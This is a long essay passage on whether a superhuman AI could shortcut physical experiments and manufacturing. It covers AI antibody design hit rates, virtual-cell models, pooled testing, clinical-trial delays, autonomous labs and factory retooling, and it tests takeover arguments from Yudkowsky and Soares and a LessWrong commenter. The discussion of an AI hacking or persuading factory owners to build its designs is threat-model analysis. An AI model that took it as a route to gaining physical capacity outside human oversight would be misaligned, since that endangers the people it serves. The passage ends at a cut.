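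BindCraft, a design program from 2025, obtained much higher hit rates by running AlphaFold 2 in reverse. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains that it starts with a random sequence and uses AlphaFold to predict how the resulting protein would fit against the target. It then calculates which changes to the sequence would raise AlphaFold's confidence in the fit, makes them, and repeats the process. The developers report hit rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. Other researchers used BindCraft unmodified to design short peptides. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports good binders for MDM2, a cancer protein, but none for the PD-1/PD-L1 pair, which several cancer drugs act on. BindCraft's developers had built it for larger molecules, so this doesn't refute their figures, but it shows how much the result depends on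 the task.

Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets with flexible loops. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* reports success rates so low that the researchers still had to screen many designs. In June 2025, Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* reported a much higher rate. The company used its model Chai-2 to design antibody fragments against 52 proteins and tested up to 20 designs per target in each of two formats. It found binders for 26 of the proteins in a single round that took under two weeks. Of 701 designs, 109 bound, a hit rate of 15.5%, whereas earlier antibody design methods had rarely exceeded 0.1%.

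Other systems followed within months, including *BoltzGen*, Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025) and the model in *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025).

| System | Targets | Designs tested per target | Targets with a binder | Who reported the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-2 (Chai Discovery) | 52 | up to 20 per format | 26 | the company |
| *BoltzGen*, nanobodies | 9 | up to 15 | 6 | the developers, with several laboratories |
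| JAM-2 (Nabla Bio) | 16 | 45 per format | 16 | the company |
| Latent-X2 | 18 | 4 to 24 per format | 9 | the developers |

(Nanobodies are small, single-chain relatives of antibodies.)

These results can't be used to rank the systems. JAM-2 had more attempts at each target than the others, and each group chose its own targets. *Evidence-aware comparison of sequence-centric machine learning for antibody discovery and optimization* notes that developers validate such systems in separate campaigns instead of on a standard benchmark. Three of the four rows come from developers, who have an interest in good results. But the groups used different models and reached broadly similar rates, so the improvement is probably real.

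If every design has the same chance *h* of binding, the number of tests that gives a 95% chance of at least one binder is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h).

For a 95% chance of finding at least one binder, a lab must test about 3,000 candidates at a hit rate of 0.1%, 18 at 15.5%, and 5 at 50%. Raising the hit rate from 0.1% to 15.5% therefore avoids almost 3,000 tests, while raising it again to 50% avoids only 13 more, so most of the possible savings have already happened. Nobody can be sure of having a binder without testing at least one candidate.

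Designs don't all have the same chance of binding, though. If every Chai-2 design had had a 15.5% chance, the company would probably have found binders for more than 40 of its 52 targets. It found them for only 26, so some targets must have been much easier than others, and testing another twenty designs against a hard one might have found nothing. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) still describes hit rates as limited and strongly dependent on the target. It also warns that filtering designs by computer can backfire. If 10 of 1,000 designs would bind, and a filter keeps 50 designs that include 4 of the binders, the hit rate rises from 1% to 8%, but the filter has discarded six of the ten binders. On a harder target, with only one or two binders per thousand designs, it could easily discard all of them.

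The number of designs tested also exaggerates the savings in money. In the 2023 work, researchers put the genes for about 80,000 designs into yeast cells, so that each cell displayed one of the proteins on its surface, and sorted the cells by whether they bound the target. Testing 20,000 designs in a pool like this doesn't cost a thousand times as much as testing 20 one by one. Testing fewer designs does save time and equipment, but probably far less than the change in hit rate suggests.

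### What a hit leaves unproved

A hit in Chai-2's tests is a protein whose measured binding signal was more than three times the background. Chai Discovery notes that a hit may not bind where the designer intended, and that a fragment may behave differently when it becomes part of a full antibody. The company says a hit may also clump together, fall apart when warmed, make a liquid too thick to inject, or provoke an immune reaction. Binding to a target also doesn't show that a molecule blocks or activates it, or how it would perform in patient trials.

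Researchers need a different kind of experiment to find out where a protein binds. In the Institute for Protein Design's *Teaching AI to build antibodies from scratch*, a team used an electron microscope to examine five designed antibodies on their targets. One design, against a coronavirus protein, had bound to the right spot in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold 3 came out after the design work, and when the team tried it on this design, it predicted the actual orientation. If they had been able to use it as a filter beforehand, they would have rejected the design without making it.

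In *Drug-like antibody design against challenging targets with atomic precision*, a follow-up on Chai-2, more than 86% of the full-length antibodies had properties comparable to those of existing drugs, and the measured structures closely matched the predicted ones. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* finds that AI models can't yet consistently predict such properties, but the designers probably didn't need to predict most of them. In the original tests, Chai-2 designed only the loops that touch the target and took the rest of the molecule from frameworks common in approved or experimental drugs. If the follow-up did the same, its antibodies got much of their good behaviour from molecules that other people had already tested at great expense. A company can avoid many experiments this way, as long as it wants something similar to an existing drug.

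### Where the data are thin

Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that fold up and bind a target, much as antibodies do. Researchers have measured far fewer aptamer structures than antibody structures. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers for two proteins, received the laboratory results and designed the next batch.

| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
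|---|---|---|---|
| Myoglobin | 10.2% (20 of 196) | 3.7% (9 of 244) | 33.5% (184 of 549) |
| Thrombin | 0% (0 of 167) | 26.0% (54 of 208) | 42.1% (131 of 311) |

The first thrombin designs all failed because the working part of each strand stuck to the short sequences that researchers attach to its ends for copying. For myoglobin, the drop in the second round came partly from better measurement. The researchers had added a check that removed strands that stuck to the test material instead of the protein, so the first round had probably made the designs look better than they were.

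The researchers also tested whether existing prediction software could have replaced the laboratory rounds. They tried twelve scores from nine tools on the third-round myoglobin library, and the designs from the laboratory cycle did better. One tool could reject strands that wouldn't fold properly, but it had no information about their target protein. By the end, the agents needed about three tests per hit, fewer than Chai-2's average of six, but they relied on results from two earlier rounds.

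Predicting how a whole cell will behave is harder. A *virtual cell* is a model that predicts how a cell will respond when someone changes something in it, such as a gene's activity. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. A laboratory can't test every combination, so a good model would be very useful.

Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such models with deliberately simple methods in 2025. One test used data from other researchers, who had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes, in human leukaemia cells and measured the effect on thousands of other genes. The models learned from all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs. The simple method added the two single effects. If activating gene A raises the activity of gene X by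 2 units and activating gene B lowers it by 0.5, this method predicts a rise of 1.5 when both are active. It can't predict any interaction between A and B, yet all seven models had larger errors than it did.

The models also had to predict the effects of changing genes that were unchanged in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a method that predicted the same average effect for every gene. Several had trained on millions of mostly undisturbed cells, which helped only slightly. Data from deliberate gene changes in another type of cell helped more. This fits the earlier point about observation and intervention, since data on undisturbed cells contain little information about what disturbing them would do.

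Later in 2025, Henry Miller and colleagues argued that common ways of scoring the models are misleading. Most changes to a single gene have small effects, so a method that always predicts the average can score well even though it can't distinguish one gene's effect from another's. They found that deep-learning models beat such methods when the scores were better calibrated. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, also reported that year that its model State outperformed simple baselines after training on more than 100 million deliberately disturbed cells. State's main task was to predict how a change already tested in some types of cell would affect another type, which is easier than predicting the effect of a change nobody has tried.

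These objections weaken the claim that the models had learned nothing useful. But beating a method that gives the same answer for every gene is a low standard, and the results fall far short of AlphaFold's for protein structures. A shortage of data can't fully explain the gap, because 100 million cells is a lot. A protein usually has much the same shape in any laboratory, while a cell's response depends on its type, its age, what it has been fed and which experiment it came from. Measuring the activity of all of a cell's genes also normally destroys it, so researchers can't observe the same cell before and after the change.

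### How far a learned model can reach

Different patterns can fit the same data but lead to different predictions beyond it. Suppose a colony of bacteria starts with one cell and doubles every hour, and a researcher counts it for five hours. Unlimited growth would produce 32 cells by then, and growth that levels off at 10,000 cells would produce 31.9, a difference too small for any realistic count to detect. After twenty hours, the first pattern would produce about a million cells and the second about 9,900. A learner that had never seen a colony run out of food might wrongly predict unlimited growth. A more knowledgeable learner would know that growth has to stop, but would need to know how much food was in the dish to predict where.

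Models that predict protein structures are less accurate when they have fewer similar examples to learn from. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Antibody Design* gives errors of about half an ångström for predictions of antibody frameworks, which differ little from one antibody to the next. For the most variable loop of nanobodies, two leading models had average errors of about four ångströms. AlphaFold 2 also becomes much less accurate when the databases contain fewer than about 30 relatives of a protein. An invented protein has no relatives, though designers can partly avoid the problem by choosing simple, very stable shapes.

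Learned models can still go well beyond their training examples. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a designed protein that binds the cancer drug exatecan. Neither the Protein Data Bank nor the main database of small-molecule crystals contained a structure of the drug, but the chemical groups that make it up were familiar. The designers began with contacts between amino acids and similar groups, then alternated between using AlphaFold 3 to predict the combined shape of the protein and drug and using another model to improve the protein's sequence.

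Other tests suggest that such models rely heavily on similarity to their training data. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found in 2025 that AlphaFold 3 and similar models placed small molecules on proteins much less accurately when the combination was unlike any they were trained on. The same year, Matthew Masters and colleagues replaced the amino acids that hold a molecule in place with ones that couldn't hold it. The models often put the molecule in the same place anyway. A chemist would have expected it to come loose, so the models had apparently learned where the molecule usually sits without fully learning what holds it there.

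A more capable learner might do better with the same data, and AlphaFold is good evidence of this. Its competitors in the 2020 test could use the same public archive, but the best of them had nearly three times its error. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues later rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it on random samples of the data. With 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, it did almost as well early in training as it did with all of them. At $100,000 each, that would be about $1 billion worth of structures instead of $14 billion. However, the researchers knew which network to build because DeepMind had already worked it out using the full archive, and they still used the databases of related sequences.

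A common rule of thumb in machine learning shows how much a better learner could save. In many tasks, the average error falls with the number of examples n roughly as

error = c × n^(−α) + e,

where c and α depend on the task and the learner, and e is the error that would remain even with unlimited examples. If α is 0.25 and e is negligible, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. But a learner with half the c needs only a sixteenth of the data to reach the same error as before. If α is 0.5, it needs a quarter. So better learners save the most data on the tasks where extra data help least. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues found that better models for translation, speech and images mostly lowered c and left α unchanged. Nobody knows whether that would also be true of a superhuman AI, which might understand the reasons behind a pattern and so improve α too.

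A better learner can't reduce e if the measurements lack the necessary information. If two cells look identical in the data but respond differently to a drug because of a protein nobody measured, every learner will get some of the predictions wrong until a laboratory measures that protein.

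## Making experiments fewer and faster

If neither existing measurements nor calculation can answer a question, somebody has to run a test. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* lists five ways, besides rereading old data, for a capable mind to get by with fewer or faster tests, all of which involve tradeoffs.

| Way to save | Example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faster test | Trying a drug on cells instead of animals | Experiments to show that the two tests agree |
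| Run many quick, less reliable tests at once | Fifteen rough measurements in place of one careful one | More materials and more copies of the apparatus |
| Combine several tests and untangle the results | Testing a mixture of blood samples | Computing power, and a test sensitive enough to work on a mixture |
| Build quicker apparatus | One bacterium that makes every drug on a list | Developing the apparatus, which also takes experiments |
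| Build something that works whichever hypothesis is true | A satellite clock with an adjustable rate | Extra parts |

Suppose a rough test gives the right yes-or-no answer 70% of the time. A laboratory that runs it fifteen times at once and takes the majority answer will be right about 95% of the time, in the time one test takes. But it has to pay for fifteen sets of materials, and the tests' errors have to be independent. If the same contaminated chemical went into every test, the tests will mostly be wrong together.

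Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that a fast AI wouldn't have to wait for laboratory staff to carry out each instruction. Such an organism might help an AI a great deal, but the AI would first have to create it with the slow staff and equipment that already exist.

Their example of building for either outcome is the GPS satellite, which they describe as carrying two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. In fact, a 1977 test satellite had a clock with a circuit that could switch the correction on. Engineers ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained time at a rate within 1% of what Einstein's theory predicts, and then switched on the correction. The engineers still ran the test, but they did it on a satellite they were launching anyway, and the switch made a wrong guess harmless. This works well for one uncertain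 fact. But ten uncertain yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and it may be impossible to build a machine that copes with all of them unless each part can be adjusted separately.

People already replace tests with thought when tests become expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers constantly test their code because a failed test costs almost nothing. They contrast this with the engineers of a space probe, who spend a long time getting it right and give it general-purpose instruments that they can redirect from Earth. But those engineers also test the probe on the ground before launch by shaking, heating and freezing it.

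### Pooled tests and the information floor

Combining tests is the easiest of the five methods to measure. In 1943, when the US army was screening recruits for syphilis, Robert Dorfman suggested mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, so the laboratory tests the men separately only after a positive result. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the mathematics that grew out of this idea.

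Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 samples, and each has a 1% chance of being positive. Testing them one by one takes 1,000 tests. If the laboratory pools them in groups of m, Dorfman's method needs an average of

1/m + 1 − 0.99^m

tests per sample. With groups of 11, the first round takes about 91 tests. Nearly 90% of the groups come back negative, and retesting the samples in the others takes about 105 more, for a total of about 196. Groups of five would need 249 tests, because there are so many groups, and groups of thirty would need 294, because so many of them come back positive.

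The laboratory can save more tests by laying the samples out in two 20-by-25 grids and testing each row and each column as a pool, which takes 90 tests. It then retests only the samples whose row and column were both positive, about 47 on average, which brings the total down to about 137.

No arrangement can go below about 81. A yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, and the uncertainty about a sample that is positive with probability q is

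−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. For q = 0.01 this comes to 0.081, or 81 bits for the thousand samples. A superhuman AI could therefore improve on Dorfman's 1943 idea by a factor of 2.4 at most, if it started with the same information and used the same kind of test. It could do better by changing either of those. Medical records might show which samples are likely to be positive, which lowers the uncertainty before any testing, and an instrument that returns a DNA sequence provides far more than one bit. The saving also depends on positives being rare. When more than about 38% of the samples are positive, Aldridge and colleagues report, no scheme beats testing them one by one.

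Pooling also takes longer. Aldridge and colleagues describe a theorem that if all the tests run at the same time, no pooling scheme can reliably sort a large number of samples with fewer than one test per sample, though schemes that tolerate a few mistakes can. The saving depends on a second round, which the laboratory can't plan until it has the results of the first. If a test takes a week, 1,000 single tests take one week and 196 pooled ones take two. A laboratory could use only about 110 tests by testing all the samples together, then half of them, and so on until it found one positive sample, then repeating the process on the rest. In its simplest form, this method runs one test at a time and would take two years. Running fewer tests would save money, but a researcher in a hurry would buy all 1,000.

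### Finding causes with fewer experiments

An experimenter can also combine interventions. Suppose a biologist wants to know which of eight genes affect which others. One method is to change the activity of one gene at a time and watch the rest. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that for N variables, this takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case, or seven for the eight genes. If the experimenter can randomize many variables at once, log₂ N + 1 experiments (rounded down) are enough, which is four for eight genes and ten for a thousand.

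One way is to label the eight genes in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment sets the activity of every gene whose first digit is 1 at random, and the second and third do the same for the other two digits. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the biologist changes one of the pair and leaves the other alone, which shows whether the changed gene affects the other. In the fourth experiment the biologist only observes. If two genes are linked and the changed gene doesn't affect the other, then the other must affect it. No experiment depends on the results of another, so unlike with pooling, all four can run at once.

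Cutting 999 experiments to ten requires strong assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences two of the variables, that there are no feedback loops, that sample selection doesn't distort the results, and that the data are perfect. They also don't count how many measurements each experiment needs. Living cells are full of feedback loops, and setting 500 genes at random might well kill a cell. If it survived, measuring one gene's effect among 500 changes would take far more cells than measuring it when only that gene was changed.

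The number of experiments needed also depends on how many variables the experimenter can change at once. For 1,024 variables, the minimum is 11 experiments without a limit and 191 if the experimenter can change only 16 at a time. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that hidden causes would roughly double the logarithmic figure that applies without a limit, to about twenty experiments for a thousand variables. An experimenter who already knows something about the system may need fewer experiments, which is where a better mind would have an advantage.

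### What the waiting in a clinical trial consists of

Drug trials take a long time because they run in phases, and each phase depends on the results of the one before. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the usual lengths. Phase 1, which checks safety in 20 to 100 people, takes several months. Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, takes up to two years. Phase 3, which compares the drug with the alternative in hundreds or thousands of patients, takes one to four years.

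Only part of this time is biological delay. Rentosertib is a drug for a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein it acts on and to design the molecule. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that rentosertib's Phase 3 trial has started and will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each at 47 hospitals and clinics in China. The company expects the trial to run until the end of 2029. Each patient's treatment takes a year because lungs scar slowly, and a much shorter trial could miss the difference between the drug and a placebo. But that accounts for only one of the trial's more than three years. Much of the rest is presumably spent finding patients, and adding sites would shorten it until there were no more people with this rare disease to recruit.

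Money can shorten some biological delays too. If 2% of a group of patients have a heart attack each year, researchers can observe a hundred heart attacks by following 5,000 patients for a year or 20,000 for three months. The larger trial is faster but much more expensive. It works only if the drug starts to protect people almost immediately, and it can't show what the drug does after five years, however many patients it includes.

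Moderna's Covid vaccine gives some idea of how much of the usual delay is administrative. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled on the design two days later. The first volunteer received an injection in March, the 30,000-person Phase 3 trial began in July, and regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Vaccines often take ten years, but Moderna saved time by overlapping stages that normally follow one another and by manufacturing doses before it knew whether they worked. The US government took on most of the financial risk by committing about $2.5 billion. The trial also went quickly because so many people were catching the disease.

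An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of more than eleven months. An AI that persuaded governments to act this way for every disease would save years, but persuasion and money only help obtain trials, which still need volunteers. Part of the delay also could not be avoided, because participants received two doses four weeks apart and researchers then had to wait for some of them to fall ill.

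### When the quick test misleads

Researchers often avoid a long wait by measuring a proxy, something that changes early and should predict the outcome they care about. Doctors can judge an HIV drug within weeks by the amount of virus in the blood, and this proxy has worked very well. The classic case of a proxy that failed comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and a portable recorder could confirm this within days, so doctors prescribed them widely. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, researchers began enrolling patients in June 1987. They first gave patients the drugs, kept the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, and randomly assigned each of them to the drug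 or a placebo. In April 1989, the researchers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because patients taking them were more likely to die. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The researchers stopped the third drug in 1991, also because of excess deaths.

A superhuman AI would probably have been suspicious of the proxy, because extra heartbeats might be a sign of a damaged heart and not the cause of death, much as a gene's activity can be a result of a disease. But some human doctors were suspicious too, which is why they wanted a trial. They had to count deaths to find out whether the drugs saved lives, and when they published the final figures they still couldn't explain the extra deaths. Results from the slow trial also have limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*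 argues that doctors applied CAST's findings to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not covered.

Proxies still mislead researchers. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that Novartis announced in September 2026 that pelacarsen had failed in a late-stage trial. The drug lowers the level of a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. People with high levels of the particle have more heart attacks, but the drug did not reduce the risk of a major heart attack or stroke.

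The quality of the proxy can matter more than the number of tests. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) try to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though making and testing compounds became far cheaper. They calculate that a small change (about 0.1) in the correlation between a test's results and results in patients can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested.

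A simple model gives a similar result. Suppose the true quality of candidate drugs follows a bell curve, and a company picks the candidate that scores best on a proxy. With 10,000 candidates and a proxy whose correlation with true quality is 0.5, the winner is on average 1.93 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.6, the winner is on average 1.94 standard deviations better.

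This is one of the better arguments for the optimists, because choosing what to measure is a task for intelligence. If a superhuman AI understood disease well enough to pick better proxies, it could save far more time than it would by running the present tests faster. But somebody would first have to check the new proxy against the slow results, as with a cell test that replaces an animal test.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

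As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the agency should decide on in early 2027. Even if it is approved, people will disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, since Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics-based simulation along with machine learning.

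Trial results for AI-discovered drugs are so far encouraging on safety and unclear on effectiveness. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80% to 90% of these drugs passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, and 40% passed Phase 2, which the researchers considered no better than usual. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a more favourable Phase 2 comparison, 45% at companies built around AI against 29% across the industry. Such figures come from small samples. The 40% in the 2024 analysis was four drugs out of ten, and if the true success rate were the industry's 29%, four or more successes in ten would still happen about a third of the time.

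Ren Feng, Insilico's chief scientific officer, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. Insilico's rentosertib did well in a small Phase 2 trial. Over twelve weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20. The 52-week trial is meant to test whether the benefit lasts.

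Insilico also reanalysed blood samples from the earlier trial with "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood. NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging* reports that the drug lowered the estimates by about 2.6 to 6.2 years, depending on the clock, with the strongest effect around the fourth week. If the clocks were reliable, they could save ageing researchers decades of waiting. But researchers disagree about whether the clocks measure ageing at all. A drug that changes blood proteins within a month may change the clocks' estimates without changing how long anyone lives, and a trial to check this would have to last for years.

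AI might also reduce the number of trials needed by predicting which ones will fail. According to KSL, only about 12% of drug candidates win approval, and the industry spends about $140 billion a year on testing in people. In July 2026, a Danish company called BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several late-stage trials before their results were known. Five of the first six forecasts were correct, and the wrong one was for pelacarsen. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the record is promising but too short to rely on.

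Stanford researchers had tens of thousands of AI agents catalogue about 50,000 past trials in less than a week. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that, among other patterns, they found drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if they acted on genes that are active mainly in one type of cell and that behave more like an on-off switch than a dimmer. A company could use this to run fewer trials that are likely to fail. However, the pattern comes from drugs chosen for other reasons, so it might not hold for drugs chosen because of it. The Stanford team plans laboratory tests.

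### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people working on their own bottlenecks. The project relied on both ideas and purchased machines, and how much each contributed matters for judging what a superhuman AI with ideas but no money could do.

Over the project's first ten years, the cost of reading a letter of DNA fell about a hundredfold, halving roughly every 18 months. Better dyes and enzymes contributed, as did software that estimated how reliable each letter was and instruments that read DNA in thin glass tubes with very little human help. Most of these improvements came from ingenuity, but laboratories had to buy many of them as equipment.

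Progress was fastest between mid-1999 and mid-2000, when the public laboratories raised their output about eightfold, to roughly 1,000 letters a second around the clock. (They spent much of the time after that closing gaps and correcting errors.) If costs fell at their average rate that year, they fell by a factor of only 1.6, and the remaining factor of five must have come from more machines, more staff and longer hours. This calculation is rough, because the new instruments may have cut costs faster than average that year. But it suggests that the laboratories achieved most of the final speedup by spending more, even though ideas account for most of the fall in price over the decade.

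A rival company, Celera, provides better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. The public project first worked out where large pieces of DNA belonged in the genome and then read each one. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, read tens of millions of short fragments, and used computers to work out how they overlapped. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's third method, accepting tangled data and using cheap calculation to untangle them, and it let Celera skip years of laboratory mapping. The company started in 1998, announced a draft in June 2000, and spent about a tenth of the public project's budget.

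Even so, the company needed about 300 of the new sequencing machines, which sold for around $300,000 each, or about $90 million in total, and one of the most powerful civilian computers of the time. It also used the public project's data, and scientists later disagreed about whether its method would have worked without that data. A superhuman AI in 1990 might have thought of the method immediately, and perhaps the better machines too, but someone would still have had to build the machines and buy hundreds of them.

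### Automated laboratories

Robots can shorten the time between experiments, and an AI that controls them can use the results of each round to choose the next. In 2015, *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* described a robot scientist called Eve, which could test every compound in a library of 14,400 or learn from the first results and test only the promising ones. To work out when selective testing was more economical, Eve's developers took the money saved on tests and subtracted the value of any good compounds the robot would miss and the cost of each extra round.

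A much larger experiment followed a decade later. OpenAI connected GPT-5, a model from August 2025 that newer systems have overtaken, to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston. The task was to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells, in a mixture of cell contents, DNA and chemicals. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the process in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates holding 78 recipes each, with four copies of every recipe. Robots mixed the recipes, left them to react and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each one made. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

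In six months, Smith and colleagues tested about 36,000 recipes, most of them in six main rounds. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and the yield per litre rose by 27%.

The reactions usually took 20 hours. Done one at a time, the 29,527 recipes of the six main rounds would have taken 67 years. Running them side by side cut that to six rounds of 20 hours, or five days in total, which is a few per cent of the six months the work took. The rest of the time went on things like sharing equipment, preparing ingredients, buying chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested and fixing problems with the liquids. The last three rounds took two months, which suggests that a better-organised laboratory could go several times faster before the reaction time became the limit.

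It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the best published recipe. They had also just improved the cell extract and the DNA. These were the two most expensive ingredients, and GPT-5 had little control over how much of them was used, because the standard procedure put the same amount of each into every well. Those amounts were smaller than in the published recipe. Going by the reported prices, using less of both accounts for more than four fifths of the saving per litre. GPT-5 deserves credit for recipes that raised the yield despite the smaller amounts, but the researchers did not compare it with a human team or a conventional search program that had the same robots.

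The experiment also relied on imperfect proxies. Small wells let the laboratory test thousands of recipes, but reactions make more protein in larger tubes, where more oxygen reaches them. Of the six finalists, the recipe with the lowest cost in tubes had the worst yield in the small wells. When the researchers used one of the finalists to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in visible amounts.

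OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", and that autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. OpenAI's claim is reasonable for a reaction that takes 20 hours and glows when it succeeds, but the same robots would do little for a drug trial that has to follow each patient's lungs for a year. Smith and colleagues also note that most of the cost of an autonomous laboratory is chemicals and disposable plastic, not staff, so replacing the scientists would leave most of the cost in place.

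Running experiments quickly doesn't help if the results are misread. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. In 2023, researchers there reported that the A-Lab had tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. The following year, a group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the software had modelled the atoms as regularly ordered, when the sample was probably a known compound with some of its atoms mixed at random. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, replied that the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do on its own, and that people could still analyse the results better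 than it could.

Both sides of the wider dispute can cite this case. The critics found the errors by reanalyzing existing data, and a more capable AI could presumably have done the same as each sample came out of the furnace. But some arrangements of atoms look nearly identical under X-rays, and telling them apart requires another instrument.

Investors have since put large sums into this kind of laboratory. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers founded to look for new materials such as superconductors, announced $300 million in funding in September 2025. Lila Sciences, which is building automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials, had raised about $550 million by that October. The founders of Periodic Labs could have spent all their money on computing but chose to build laboratories as well, which suggests that some people who helped build leading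 AI systems think those systems need physical experiments. The funding doesn't prove that the approach works.

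## Tools, factories and practical skill

If a laboratory finds a better superconductor, it will have a few grams of it. Making tonnes takes factories, which need machines, materials and people who know how to run them. *Contra EY* uses the pencil as an example. Its wood, graphite, lacquer, rubber and metal travel from several countries by rail and ship, and *Contra EY* estimates that tens of millions of people help make one in some way. It predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could supply itself without human help.

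The 30-year figure is based on how long people took to develop aeroplanes, LED lighting and other inventions. One commenter objects that some of these, such as the submarine, developed slowly because for long periods nobody felt much need for them. The figure is therefore a weak guide to what an AI could do. The essay's argument about factories is stronger and comes mostly from another LessWrong commenter, anonymousaisafety.

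### Why hacking a factory isn't enough

anonymousaisafety is answering the idea that an AI could "just" hack a factory and have it produce whatever the AI designs. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular set of products, and switching to a different one means physically changing the machines. People also load the raw materials, carry half-finished goods from one automated line to the next, and test or assemble the result. A 3D printer looks like an exception, but it can make only certain shapes from certain materials, and somebody usually has to clean up the parts and bolt them together.

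The AI would first need a factory it could reconfigure over a network. It would have to get one built with today's machines and wait for the parts. People couldn't have prepared this factory in advance, because engineers design a product before they design the tools to make it. Instead of hacking a factory, the AI could persuade its owners or outbid their customers, but anonymousaisafety points out that it would still have to wait for new tools and parts.

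Some factories need people only part of the time. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has long had production lines that can run unattended for weeks, but somebody still has to stock them and collect what they make.

Retooling can also be fast. In March 2020, General Motors agreed to help a small company called Ventec make ventilators for Covid patients. GM refitted an electronics plant in Indiana, shipped the first ventilators about a month later, and had made 30,000 by the end of August, under a government contract worth $489 million. An AI with that much money and cooperation could presumably do as well. But Ventec was already selling its ventilator, GM had a suitable building, and suppliers were eager to help. A new product would first have needed a design, tests and new suppliers.

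### Advanced chips

anonymousaisafety's main example of a long lead time is the computer chip. Even with all the specialised machinery in place, a chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make. Customers rarely notice, because factories always have chips at every stage of production, but the delay becomes obvious when demand suddenly rises.

Manufacturers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. An advanced chip has around 80 patterned layers, and a common rule of thumb is that each takes 1 to 1.5 days, so completing them all takes about 11 to 17 weeks. Testing and packaging add a few more weeks.

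anonymousaisafety expects a superintelligence to shorten this, and asks whether it could get to ten weeks or to one. Much of the time goes on waiting for a free machine. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a job that needs a machine for S hours spends an average of

S / (1 − u)

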